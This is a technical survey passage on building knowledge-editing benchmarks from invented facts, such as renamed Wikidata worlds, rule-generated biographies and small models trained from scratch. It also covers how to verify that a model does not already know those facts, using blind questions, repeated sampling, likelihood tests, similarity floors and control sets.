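Even the better request gives the model some help. An unedited model might guess: "The Tarnholt Bridge Trust will close its footbridge on Friday for repairs. The trust will spend £2 million on the work." Every detail is wrong, but the guess shares 13 words with the report, in the same order, and gets a ROUGE-L of 36. Some of these words come from the request, and the rest are common in local news stories.

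The answers to short questions about the report vary in how easy they are to guess. A model is very unlikely to guess the name Ilse Quennerby, but it might guess a toll of 35p, and it has an even chance of guessing correctly whether the trust will keep the turnstile.

### A poem from seed to test

The edit target for a poem is its wording, so it doesn't need a fact sheet. The seed should instead steer the generator away from its usual forms. Here it specifies four unrhymed lines about a wet day in town, with the words "ladles", "gravel" and "dentist". It also includes an invented title and poet, "Inventory, Wet Tuesday" by Odile Marrack, so that the request can refer to exactly one text.

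> Nine ladles hang above the shut canteen.
> The gravel keeps its receipts of boots.
> Somebody's umbrella votes against the wind
> and loses, twice, outside the dentist's.

The edit request is "Recite 'Inventory, Wet Tuesday' by Odile Marrack." The poem doesn't rhyme, which makes its line endings harder to predict. Few models would assign high probability to "ladles" after "Nine" or "votes" after "umbrella", but "against the wind" is a common phrase, so its last word would probably have low surprisal.

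The same types of question then work for both texts, although they test different things.

| Test | News report | Poem |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | What did the Tarnholt Bridge Trust announce on 9 March 2017? (the report) | Recite "Inventory, Wet Tuesday" by Odile Marrack. (the four lines) |
| Generalisation | What was the Tarnholt Bridge Trust's news on 9 March 2017? (the report) | How does Odile Marrack's "Inventory, Wet Tuesday" go? (the four lines) |
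| Short question | Who looked through the Tarnholt Bridge Trust's ledgers? (Ilse Quennerby) | What hangs above the canteen in "Inventory, Wet Tuesday"? (nine ladles) |
| Portability | In 2017, how long ago had the Tarnholt Bridge Trust repaid its loan? (59 years) | Which verb in "Inventory, Wet Tuesday" suggests an election? (votes) |
| Locality | Which river does the Clifton Suspension Bridge cross? (same answer as before the edit) | What is the first line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18? (same answer as before the edit) |

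For the news report, the short question and the portability question matter most, since a model that has learned the news should be able to use it in its own words. For the poem, the efficacy question matters most, and the scoring should be strict because a model that answers with a different poem about umbrellas and gravel, even a good one, has not learned the original.

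## Invented entities and invented worlds

A model that has never encountered the invented Tarnholt Bridge Trust has nothing stored about it, true or false. But when a counterfactual edit gives Wellington a false twin city, the model has already learned a lot about Wellington, and that knowledge can help it predict the new answer or make it keep giving an old one. In triple notation, every slot $(s, r, \emptyset)$ is empty for an invented subject, whereas a counterfactual edit changes one object in a record that is mostly full.

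Inventing an entity guarantees that the model has no prior knowledge of it, unless the name happens to belong to someone real. This doesn't rule out correct guesses, since anyone could infer from the name that the Tarnholt Bridge Trust looks after a bridge.

Researchers invent entities in three main ways. They rename the entities in real facts, generate new facts from rules, or train a small model on invented data alone.

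### Renaming real facts

*SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) takes facts from Wikidata and changes the names. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and Toronto becomes Metrovale. The connections between the facts stay the same, so the invented world is as complex as the real one.

The names have to change consistently. If Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto must become the University of Metrovale, or a reader would lose a clue that the real name gives. Gu and colleagues therefore worked out which names contain other names and renamed the shorter ones first. For each entity, they gave GPT-4o-mini its type and the new names of related entities and asked for a fictional name, so that a city, for example, gets a name that suits a city.

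They also moved every date by 39 years, which preserves the order of events and the gaps between them. They left other numbers out of the renaming because a number can reveal which entity is meant, as a height of 8,848 metres would for Everest under any name.

GPT-5-mini then wrote an encyclopedia-style page about each entity, using the invented names first. It had nothing to add from memory about a country that doesn't exist, whereas it might have added something about Vienna to a page about Austria. It then tagged each name with an identifier and produced a second version with the real names. This gave two matching sets of more than 6,000 pages, covering about 161,000 facts. Two researchers compared 798 of the facts with the pages and found no contradictions.

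In one printed pair, the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born in Brooklyn in 1935, becomes Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood in 1974. The two pages have the same sentences in the same order. The date shift moves an award that Silverberg won in 2004 into the future, to 2043.

Renaming can leave traces of the original, because the day and month of each date survive, as does the pattern of facts around an entity. To test for this, Gu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a page described a real entity under a changed name, asked it to guess which, and discarded every page it guessed correctly. This test is stricter than ordinary use, in which nobody tells the model about the renaming, but a different model might recognise pages that GPT-5-mini missed. The conversion back to real names also has small faults. In the real version, one printed question about when the historian Jules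 Michelet began living in "Arathon" apparently still contains an invented name.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a simpler form of renaming to study how a model can outperform the sources it learns from. They kept the structure of a Wikidata-based graph, had GPT-4o-mini replace the names, and put each fact into a template such as "The {relation} of {head} is {tail}." They inferred from the fictional names that the facts were new. This is probably right for GPT-2, the small 2019 model they trained, but testing whether the model already knew the facts would give stronger evidence.

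### The knowledge advantage gap

Because the two versions differ only in names and dates, a difference in a model's scores should reflect what it knew about the real entities. Gu and colleagues call this difference the knowledge advantage gap:

$$\text{KA} = P_R - P_S$$

Here $P_R$ and $P_S$ are the model's scores on the real and synthetic versions of a task. The main task has 1,200 questions, each combining two to four facts, such as who gave their name to the city where a certain actor was born. The scores in the table measure word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

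| Setting | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, synthetic | KA | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real | Gemini 2.0 Flash, synthetic | KA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| One search for documents | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Searching and reasoning in turn | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| Ten documents supplied, including all the necessary ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

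The first row is the most useful for editing because, without documents, the models could answer about a fifth of the real questions but almost none of the synthetic ones. An edit that inserted the synthetic facts would therefore start from a pre-edit score near zero.

With the right documents in the prompt, all four models tested did slightly better on the synthetic version. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model's own knowledge of real entities distracts it from the text. The result also answers the objection that strange names might simply be harder to read, since that should have lowered the synthetic scores here as well.

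The gap after a search also arises because the search system, which itself relies on a language model, found fewer of the necessary documents in the synthetic version (45% against 56% for a single search with GPT-5-mini). KA therefore measures the whole system's advantage, only part of which comes from answers the model remembered.

The other task was to get from one page to another by clicking links, in at most 30 steps. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it reached the target in 50.8% of the real cases and 19.8% of the synthetic ones. When it could also see the text of each page, it reached the target in 52.3% of the real cases and 30.6% of the synthetic ones.

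### Using matched pairs to test edits

Gu and colleagues did not edit any models, but their design would suit editing well. A researcher could take a real fact, such as Hinton's employment at the University of Toronto, and its invented counterpart, Caleb Ardent's employment at the University of Metrovale. The researcher would ask the unedited model about both, insert each fact into a separate copy of the model, and ask again.

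Suppose the average score rises from 35% to 80% on the real facts and from 0% to 55% on their twins. The twins show that the edit's success rate without help from prior knowledge is 55%. If prior knowledge only contributed answers the model could already give, the formula $k + (1-k)e$ would predict a score of $0.35 + 0.65 \times 0.55$, or about 71%, on the real facts. The 9-point gap between that and the actual 80% would measure how much easier it is to edit in half-known answers, an effect that neither normalised gain nor a filter can detect.

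The comparison would be harder to interpret if the real facts were updates, because a previously learned answer could lower the score on real facts while familiarity raised it. Portability questions would also need extra preparation. A model can infer the city of Hinton's employer from facts it has already learned, but to answer the same question about Ardent, it would first need the page about the University of Metrovale, either in its prompt or in earlier training.

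### People and worlds made from rules

A program can also generate facts that are not based on real ones. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) did this for short biographies in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*. Their program combined first, middle and last names from lists, then gave each person a birth date, city, university, subject of study and employer. It put each attribute into one of 50 sentence templates and shuffled the sentences. The full training set contains 133,408 biographies of 50,000 people.

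Generating biographies by rule let Ou and colleagues set how many each person had, from 1 to 27, so they could compare common knowledge with rare knowledge. It also makes the chance of a lucky guess easy to calculate. The program draws each birth date from 30 days, 12 months and 126 years, so a random guess has a 1 in 45,360 chance of being right.

The results are less realistic than renamed facts. One sentence reads "Liora Shane Driscoll is an expert in the making in Agronomy." The date rule allows a birthday on 30 February, and birth years run from 1900 to 2025, so a person listed as working at Google could be an infant.

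The design follows earlier work on invented biographies by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. According to *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026), that work found that a model could answer questions from stored knowledge only if its training data had been augmented to present the facts in varied forms. A model edited with only one sentence about an invented person may likewise be unable to answer questions about what it was taught.

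TOFU, a 2024 benchmark by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, uses invented authors to test unlearning. Researchers first fine-tune a model on facts about the authors, then try to make it forget some of those facts. Because the authors are invented, the researchers know exactly where the model learned each fact. With a real author, they could never be sure they had found every source.

PhantomWiki (2025) generates fictional worlds on demand, so a researcher can use a new one for each test. This protects against contamination better than keeping one dataset secret. Since the program created the world, it also has the correct answer to every question. Gu and colleagues object that such work tends to leave out the complexity and interconnection of real collections of text.

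*MIXSD* (2026) describes KGFact, a dataset of invented facts built to measure how much a model forgets when it learns something new. A program creates people, places, organisations and other entities and links them at random with relations such as "is employed by", making sure that each question has one answer. The smaller version has 50 entities and the larger one 175.

Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, answered none of the KGFact questions correctly before training. On the smaller set, they answered 84% to 100% correctly when the prompt contained the relevant facts among 50 others, so they had failed because they lacked the knowledge rather than because the questions were unclear. Before editing, they scored 10%, 16% and 19% on a sample from MQuAKE, whose facts are about real entities.

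A companion dataset, KGFunc, replaces facts with seven invented arithmetic operations on the digits of a number. Each operation has a meaningless label, and the model has to infer the rule from ten worked examples in the prompt. The Qwen3 models got at most 2.9% right before training. Invented operations like these could extend editing tests to procedures, which EditEverything covers only with public problems.

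Invented names also make it easier to see when training material leaks into unrelated answers. After ordinary fine-tuning on the larger KGFact set, about half of the smallest model's wrong answers on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, contained an entity from KGFact. A model trained on the smaller set answered an arithmetic question with "Ormavel Valley". If the training facts had been about Paris or London, such a leak would have looked like an ordinary mistake.

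Ordinary fine-tuning taught the 8-billion-parameter model every fact in the smaller set but also lowered its average on five general tests from 72.2 to 46.1. *MIXSD* proposes training the model on text that it partly writes itself, which mixes words chosen when the model can see the new fact with words chosen when it cannot. With an even mixture, the model recalled 97% of the facts and averaged 72.4 on the general tests.

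*MIXSD* treats MEMIT as not applicable to KGFact, presumably because the unedited model stores none of the benchmark's facts for the method to locate. MEMIT could in principle attach a fact to an unfamiliar name, since the model produces an internal state for that name as it does for any other.

### Are facts about invented subjects harder to learn?

If models learned facts about invented people much more slowly than facts about real ones, a benchmark of invented people would underestimate how well editing methods work. Two studies have compared the learning speeds and found different results.

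Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 models on real and fictional entities. For each real entity with a short Wikipedia article, they created a similar fictional one. Gottfried Dienst, the Swiss referee of the 1966 World Cup final, has a counterpart called Gotthard Dietrich. They made up 120 facts about each entity, including numbers, categories and emotions. The facts came in pairs that could not both be true. In one pair, for example, Dietrich showed either 317 or 305 yellow cards in his career.

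The facts about real entities were also invented, so the model could not already know them. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of a familiar subject. Zhao and colleagues found no major effect, although they report this result only as a chart. The form of the training data mattered much more. The model learned the facts far better from question-and-answer pairs than from encyclopedia-style articles, and numbers were harder to learn than categories.

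Those factors help to explain a poor result on real news in the same paper. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about sport and weather in 2024, it answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. The articles were long, numerous and full of figures, so someone who compared this score with one from short questions about invented people might wrongly attribute the difference to real events being harder to learn.

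Ou and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about familiar subjects. Their data included one celebrity with invented attributes for every four invented people. Small models, with 124 million to 1.3 billion parameters, learned the facts about celebrities more easily throughout training.

Differences in fame most likely explain the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose obscure entities because it is hard to invent facts about famous ones without contradicting something well known. Gemini may have had little more information about most of them than about their fictional counterparts. Names could also have contributed to the celebrities' advantage. Celebrities usually have distinctive names, whereas the invented names in the biographies come from shared lists, so a model has to distinguish Liora Shane Driscoll from many other Lioras and Driscolls.

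On this evidence, invented entities are a reasonable substitute for obscure real ones, but testing on them may underestimate how well an editing method works on famous people.

Placing an invented person in the real world also risks contradicting real facts. Zhao and colleagues checked their fictional articles for such conflicts, yet in one printed example Dietrich referees a semi-final between Atlético Madrid and Fiorentina in the 1962 European Cup Winners' Cup. The two clubs actually met in that year's final. A model that has learned the real result would have some prior knowledge that contradicts the article.

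### A model trained only on invented facts

The surest way to know what a model has learned is to control all its training data. Iofinova and Alistarh trained a 31-million-parameter model from scratch on an invented world whose facts are triples of numbers. For example, (125, 2, 48) means that subject 125 has the value 48 for relation 2. Each subject has six relations, and each relation has 400 possible values. Subjects, relations and values have separate tokens, so unrelated facts can't overlap by happening to share a word.

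The number of subjects was increased until the model could only just hold all the facts. With 120,000 subjects, the model gave the right value 95% of the time after training on each fact 460 times. Training took about a day on one GPU and an edit took minutes, so many experiments were practical.

The experiments compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and ROME. LoRA's rank limits how complex its change to the weights can be. The ranks tested ranged from 32 to 128, compared with 256 for full fine-tuning. For fine-tuning and LoRA, the training data mixed 250 copies of each edited fact with facts that should stay the same. A rank of 32 was enough to change one fact without much damage to the rest, while ROME failed about 5% of the time. Changing ten facts to ten different values required a rank of at least 64, and higher ranks damaged other facts more.

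Two further worlds tested whether an edit carries over to related facts:

- **Linked facts:** the value of the second relation always matches the value of the first. ROME changed the first every time, but the second followed in only 90% of cases.
- **Nested facts:** each value has an attribute of its own, as when Mary works at Acme, Acme is in Springfield, and Mary therefore lives in Springfield. Editing the equivalent of Mary's employer almost never changed the equivalent of her home, whichever method Iofinova and Alistarh used.

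The failure on nested facts may be due more to the model than to the editing methods. The training data stated each person's home directly, so the model could memorise it without learning the rule that links employer to home. The number of subjects it could store fell to about 80,000, which suggests that it did memorise the homes, since storing the rule once would have taken very little space. If the model has no link between employer and home, an edit to one will not change the other.

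Low portability in an ordinary model is ambiguous in the same way. Full control over the training data helps resolve this, but the results apply to a tiny six-layer model trained without real language. For example, ROME worked best in the first layer of that model, whereas Meng and colleagues found the decisive states in the middle layers of GPT models.

### Choosing a construction

| | Renamed real facts | Facts generated from rules | Small model trained from scratch |
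|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty that the facts are new | High after testing, but dates and structure can leave traces | High, though names may coincide and some answers are easy to guess | Complete |
| Realism | Real relations in fluent prose | Usually simple sentences and random combinations | Very low |
| Cost | $372 in model fees for SynthWorlds, about half of it for the novelty check | Little more than a script and lists of names | About a day of computing per model in Behemoth |
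| Best suited to | Measuring the effect of prior knowledge | Inserting facts and controlling how often they occur | Overwriting facts and tracing side effects |

For most editing benchmarks, renamed facts seem the best value. A set of 161,000 costs $372, which is cheap enough to make a new set once models have trained on the old one. Facts generated from rules are better when the experiment depends on an exact quantity, such as how many times a fact appears or the odds of guessing it.

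An invented entity normally allows a researcher to test only insertion, because the model has no earlier fact about it to overwrite. Behemoth is an exception, since Iofinova and Alistarh trained the model on the original facts and edited only those it had learned correctly. A researcher could do the same with a large model by first training it on Caleb Ardent's employer and then editing in a new one. However, Iofinova and Alistarh caution that a model may store facts from later fine-tuning differently from those learned early in training. Facts added by fine-tuning might be easier to replace than facts the model learned from thousands of web pages.

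Ordinary knowledge still applies to entities with invented names. Gu and colleagues preserve it on purpose, because a test of reasoning would make little sense in a world where hospitals had no doctors. An unedited model can therefore answer correctly that an invented hospital employs doctors, so portability questions that ordinary knowledge can answer still need a pre-edit score.

Some portability questions work best if only the subject is new. For example, a researcher could insert the fact that Liora Shane Driscoll, an invented person, works at Google, then ask in which state her employer has its headquarters. The model can already identify where Google is but can't connect Google to her without the edit. Asking which country she lives in would be a poor test, because every city on the list is in the United States.

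## Testing that a model does not already know the facts

A model may already know the facts in a synthetic text, because "synthetic" describes only where the text came from, and whether a text is unknown depends on the particular model. GPT-4o could write an account of the Moon landing that every target model already knows, while the minutes of a real village council may be unknown to all of them. GPT-4o wrote the news and poems in EditEverything, so a target model is less likely to know them already, but only a test on that model can show whether it does.

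The usual test is a blind question, which the model must answer without seeing the passage. If the model fails, researchers conclude that it does not know the fact, but recent work suggests that this is often wrong for real facts.

### Facts that a model holds but does not state

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish storing a fact from recalling it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article up to the word before the answer, which is close to the context in which the fact would have appeared in training. They counted a fact as stored if the model usually either completed the sentence correctly or correctly answered a question placed at the same point. They counted it as recalled only if the model also correctly answered four questions without the article. Two followed the direction of the original sentence (where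 did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Part of that gap comes from the strict definition, which counted a fact as not recalled if the model failed any one of four questions. But when models could write out their reasoning before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had missed, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

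In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme version in smaller models, including Llama 3 8B. They asked about 1,700 questions, such as who a person's spouse is, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal states whether an answer was correct. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Averaged over three models, measured knowledge was 40% higher using internal states than using output probabilities, but for Llama the difference was only 14%.

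These results matter most for benchmarks made of real facts. A filter like HalluEditBench's removes facts the model states when asked, but it can miss facts the model has stored and fails to state. A model has no source from which to learn an invented fact unless the benchmark has leaked. Failing a blind question about the Tarnholt Bridge Trust is therefore much better evidence that the model does not know the answer than failing a question about a real person's spouse.

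### Blind questions and repeated sampling

Benchmark authors often reword a blind question to make the test more thorough, but this adds little on average. In 104 statistical comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions in the source's wording and natural rewordings of them. Reversing the direction of the question had a larger effect, lowering GPT-5's recall of its stored facts from 82.9% to 74%. Rewording is still worth doing, because answers about individual facts can switch between right and wrong while the average stays the same. The unedited models in HalluEditBench correctly answered some rewordings of questions they had failed.

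A good blind test would use at least four prompts for each fact: the original question, a rewording, a reversed question, and the passage cut off just before the answer. The cut-off passage is probably the most sensitive to leaks, because a model trained on the passage would be continuing text from its training data.

Sampling several answers to each prompt catches knowledge that surfaces only sometimes. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all miss it is

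$$(1-p)^n$$

A test with eight attempts, the number Calderon and colleagues used, has a 43% chance of missing an answer that the model gives with 10% probability and a 92% chance of missing one it gives with 1% probability. Even with 1,000 attempts, the chance of missing an answer that the model gives with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is more than a third.

A fact should be dropped if the model answers correctly even once. This will remove some facts that the model only guessed, but a question that a model can guess is a poor test of an edit anyway. The prompt should also require an answer, because a model that is allowed to say it doesn't know may do so when its best guess would have been right.

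### Multiple choice and likelihood

A model can often recognise an answer that it fails to produce. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were harder than the originals when models had to write the answer, but not when the questions were multiple choice. Multiple choice can therefore detect knowledge that blind, open-ended questions miss. However, a model can also score well by guessing, and models are surprisingly good at guessing facts that other models invented.

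Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 subjects, from physics to religion. Other models then answered them. The models averaged 54% correct on the questions they attempted, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The average rose to 86% when the question writer had first written a paragraph about the concept, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models.

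The concepts did not exist, so nobody could have known the answers. The correct option was often the longest, particularly for questions based on a paragraph, but always choosing it did not explain the scores. On questions written without a paragraph, models did best when the same model or one from the same family had written them. A benchmark author can reduce correct guessing by using a generator model from a different developer and by asking for names and numbers, which are harder to infer than explanations. The models in this experiment are more than two years old, and nothing suggests that newer ones are worse at guessing.

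Likelihood tests don't need the model to write or choose anything. They compare the probability that the model assigns to the edit target with the probabilities of alternatives. Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge as the share of comparisons that the correct answer wins. With one edit target $o^*$ and $m$ wrong alternatives $a_1, \dots, a_m$ to question $x$, this is

$$K = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{P(o^* \mid x) > P(a_j \mid x)\}$$

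A model that has not learned the facts should average 0.5, but only if the alternatives are as plausible as the correct answer. If the correct name for a piano tuner is "Ilse Quennerby" and the alternative is "Mary Jones", the correct name would score lower whether or not the model had learned about the Tarnholt Bridge Trust. The opposite bias is more common, because generator models tend to write a natural correct answer and weaker alternatives. When Zhou and colleagues picked the option to which an open model assigned the highest probability, they correctly answered about a third of the questions without a paragraph and roughly half of the others.

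Random choice removes this bias. The generator could propose four tolls for the bridge, say 20p, 35p, 50p and 80p, and the researcher could pick the edit target at random. A model may rank one toll above the others, but its ranking can't depend on the researcher's pick unless it has been exposed to the result. Over many facts, an uncontaminated model should rank the edit target first a quarter of the time, which makes likelihood a clean test for leaks. The test requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, and *Inside-Out* suggests that output probabilities can miss some of what a model has stored.

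### Searching the training data

Searching the training data seems like the most direct test, but researchers can do it only for the few models whose developers publish the data. A search for exact strings can rule out exact copies, but it misses paraphrases and translations. A match does not show that the model retained the text. Models may also guess correctly when there is no match, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that models can sometimes complete texts they never trained on, because other texts overlap with them.

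When a model's training data is unpublished, the nearest substitute for searching it is a web search for each invented name. This takes seconds and would catch names that belong to real people, which a blind question about invented details might miss.

### FictionalQA's blind and informed test

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each of FictionalQA's 7,500 questions twice, first without the invented document and then with it in the prompt. For the first attempt, they instructed GPT-4o to reply with a fixed phrase if it didn't know the answer. GPT-4o also graded both attempts against the document and the correct answer.

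A model that answers correctly in the blind attempt already knows the fact or can guess it. The informed attempt identifies faulty questions, which a model gets wrong even with the document in front of it. Without the informed attempt, a question too vague to answer would look ideal, because every model fails it blind.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept a question if GPT-4o had failed it without the source document and no other question had exactly the same wording. That left 3,036 questions, or 40% of the original set. They don't report how many questions each condition removed, but they mention a significant number of duplicates, so the other 60% were not necessarily guessable. They did not filter out questions that GPT-4o failed with the document, and some faulty questions remained. Of the questions that Llama 3.1 8B learned to answer during training, GPT-4o had failed 7–10% even with the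 document.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran the blind test on GPT-4o, which had written the questions, and not on the versions of Llama and Gemma that they trained. This is a defensible screen for guessing, since a model is usually among the best at guessing its own inventions. It is weaker evidence about what Llama and Gemma knew, because their training data differs from GPT-4o's. In a separate check before training, the Llama and Gemma models could complete almost none of the documents' last 50 tokens exactly, so they had probably not memorised the text. It is less clear whether they could already answer the questions, because the larger models beat random guessing on the multiple-choice version before training.

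Faulty answer options probably explain much of that head start. Kirchenbauer and colleagues built the options by collecting answers to other questions and using a small model to pick those with a similar grammatical form. One question asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, and the options are "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". Only the last is a person's name, so the question can be answered without the document. They later released a version with options written for each question, which includes four attempts at each question without the document and four with it, but they did not use this version in their experiments.

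### The floor under similarity scores

When the edit target is a whole paragraph and researchers score the model's output by its similarity to that paragraph, an unedited model never scores 0, even if the passage is new to it. Only the part of a post-edit score above the unedited model's score can be due to the edit.

Jiang and colleagues are unusual in reporting this floor. The scores below are theirs for Llama 3 8B on UnKEBench, and the normalised gains are calculated from those scores.

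| Method | Embedding similarity | Gain | ROUGE-L | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 63.18 | – | 23.67 | – |
| FT-L | 40.31 | −62% | 11.39 | −16% |
| ROME | 72.16 | 24% | 23.74 | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 76.21 | 35% | 30.49 | 9% |
| AnyEdit | 97.76 | 94% | 92.96 | 91% |

Most of ROME's embedding-similarity score of 72 is the floor, so it is weak evidence that the edit partly worked. Its ROUGE-L rose by only 0.07, well within the reported margin of about half a point. The edit seems to have moved the model's answers closer to the passage's subject without teaching it any more of the wording. If the model had learned the passage's names and dates, ROUGE-L should have risen more, because those have few synonyms.

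A passage about a journalist named John Mayne, also from UnKEBench, shows where the floor comes from. According to the passage, Mayne has worked as a journalist for over a decade, has written for *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*, spoke to *The Huffington Post* about a passion for the job, and holds a degree from "a top university". The question asks about Mayne's background and experience in journalism, so it already gives away the profession. Almost anything that a model writes about a journalist's career will resemble the passage. (There was also a real John Mayne, a Scottish poet who died in 1836 and worked as a newspaper editor in London.)

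Two of the answers after editing resembled the passage without containing its specific claims. After an edit with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 described a British journalist who had written for *The Times* and reported from the Middle East. After an edit with UnKE, it reproduced the passage's first 13 words and then praised Mayne's "well-researched articles" without naming any publication. Both answers describe the right kind of person and would probably score well for embedding similarity. The answer after an edit with AnyEdit was correct word for word.

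A vague passage can therefore be unknown to the model and still easy to match. A researcher could measure how much of a score comes from the subject alone by having the generator write a second version of each passage, with the same subject and form but different details, and comparing the model's answers with both. An answer equally close to both versions contains nothing specific to the edit target. Counting the correct names, dates and numbers would also distinguish the AlphaEdit answer from the AnyEdit one.

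The floor also depends on how the question is worded. On AKEW's paragraphs based on CounterFact, unedited Llama 3 scored 64 for embedding similarity on the original questions and 40 on the reworded ones. Using a single floor for the whole benchmark would make generalisation look much worse than it is.

Omitting the unedited model's score can hide damage as well as exaggerate success. In *ManiEdit*, Liu and colleagues tested nine methods on Qwen 2.5 with 500 UnKEBench edits in a row, but their main table doesn't include the unedited model. Seven methods scored between 8 and 35 for similarity, while Jiang and colleagues measured 64 for the same model without any edit. If both papers computed similarity in the same way, those seven methods left the model further from the edit targets than it was before editing. A reader who assumed a starting point of 0 would instead take 35 for a modest success.

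### Scores can rise on facts that nobody taught

Even when a model's pre-edit score is near zero or a known floor, its improvement after training may not come entirely from learning the facts. Training on synthetic documents may teach the model what such documents are like, which can improve its answers about documents it has never seen.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues found this when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the documents covering two-thirds of the events in FictionalQA. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about those events and the remaining third.

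| Events | Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included in training | 1,984 | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 |
| Left out of training | 1,052 | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 |

The model improved almost as much on events it had never read about as on the events in training. The gains differ by 0.5 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points even if the questions are independent, so the experiment provides no clear evidence that the model learned any particular event. Someone who tested only the events in training would have reported a 13-point gain in factual knowledge.

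Some of the shared improvement came from avoiding bad options. "Western and Eastern" appeared in almost a third of the option lists, and the unedited model often chose it. Even excluding the questions on which the model had merely stopped choosing that option, it learned to answer 21% of the questions it had failed about the trained events and 19% of those about the others. Kirchenbauer and colleagues looked for shared names and words that might explain the rest and found no special overlap. They conclude that the model mostly learned general patterns in the fictional documents.

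The remedy is a control set: synthetic facts from the same generator and the same prompts that nobody ever edits into the model. Researchers should assign facts to the two groups at random, and then test both before and after editing. If $A$ is the share of correct answers, the effect of the edits is

$$(A_{\text{edited, after}} - A_{\text{edited, before}}) - (A_{\text{control, after}} - A_{\text{control, before}})$$

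For FictionalQA this gives 0.5 points instead of 13.4.

Locality questions can't replace a control set, because they test whether a model keeps answers it already has, whereas control questions test whether it gets better at answering questions to which it should have no answer. That improvement is likely to be largest for methods that train on many documents or apply many edits in a row. A model probably learns nothing about how GPT-4o writes news from a single ROME edit, but asking one control question after each edit takes almost no extra compute.

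The edited and control events must not share names or places. If a control event takes place in a town from an edited event, a correct answer about the town reflects knowledge gained from the edit, and subtracting it would understate the edit's effect.

### A protocol with numbers

The following plan tests an editing method on invented news facts. The results in it are made up for illustration.

1. **Write the facts.** The generator model writes 700 facts about 700 separate events, with four equally plausible answers for each. A random draw decides which answer becomes the edit target.
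2. **Screen for prior knowledge.** The unedited target model answers the four blind prompts described above, eight times each. It gets 40 facts right at least once, and the researcher drops them.
3. **Screen for faulty questions.** The model answers each question with the passage in the prompt. It fails 60, which leaves 600 facts.
4. **Divide the facts.** A random draw assigns 300 to be edited and 300 to the control set.
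5. **Test again with new questions.** The researcher writes one new question about each fact, and the unedited model answers it once. It gets none of the 300 questions about the facts to be edited right, and none of the controls.
6. **Edit and repeat.** After the edits, the model answers 186 of the 300 edited questions correctly (62%) and 9 of the 300 controls (3%). The effect of the edits is 59 points, with a standard error of about 3.

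Zero correct answers in step 5 don't prove that the model knows none of the facts. If it could answer a share $p$ of such questions, the chance of seeing no correct answer in $n$ independent trials would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model answers none of 300 sampled questions correctly, the researcher can be 95% confident that it already knows less than about 1% of the facts. This estimate uses the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials when there are no correct answers. One correct answer would raise the limit to 1.6%, and three would raise it to 2.6%.

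The trials have to be independent, so the plan uses one question from each of 700 events instead of many questions about a few. Asking one question 300 times would not test whether the model knows the other facts.

The new questions in step 5 are also essential. In step 2, the researcher dropped every fact the model got right on the screening prompts, so applying the rule of three to the remaining answers, all of them failures, would be circular. Even with new questions, the limit covers only what the model can say in reply to this kind of question. It doesn't cover knowledge that shows up only in internal states, although there is little reason to expect such knowledge of an invented fact.

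The random draw in step 1 allows a separate check for leaks. With four candidates, the unedited model should rank the edit target first for about 75 of the 300 facts, with a standard deviation of 7.5. A count of 81 would be consistent with chance, but a count above 90 would suggest that the model has seen the benchmark.

For long passages, steps 5 and 6 would use similarity scores, and the second version of each passage would supply the floor.

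### How long a set stays unknown

Even if a model does not know the facts in a benchmark, its successor may. Gu and colleagues give the example of MuSiQue, a set of questions that combine several facts. It was released in 2021 and built from questions that models could not answer without the supporting documents. Without any documents, Llama 3.3 70B now scores over 26% for word overlap with the correct answers, and researchers still use the set to test how well systems find and combine information.

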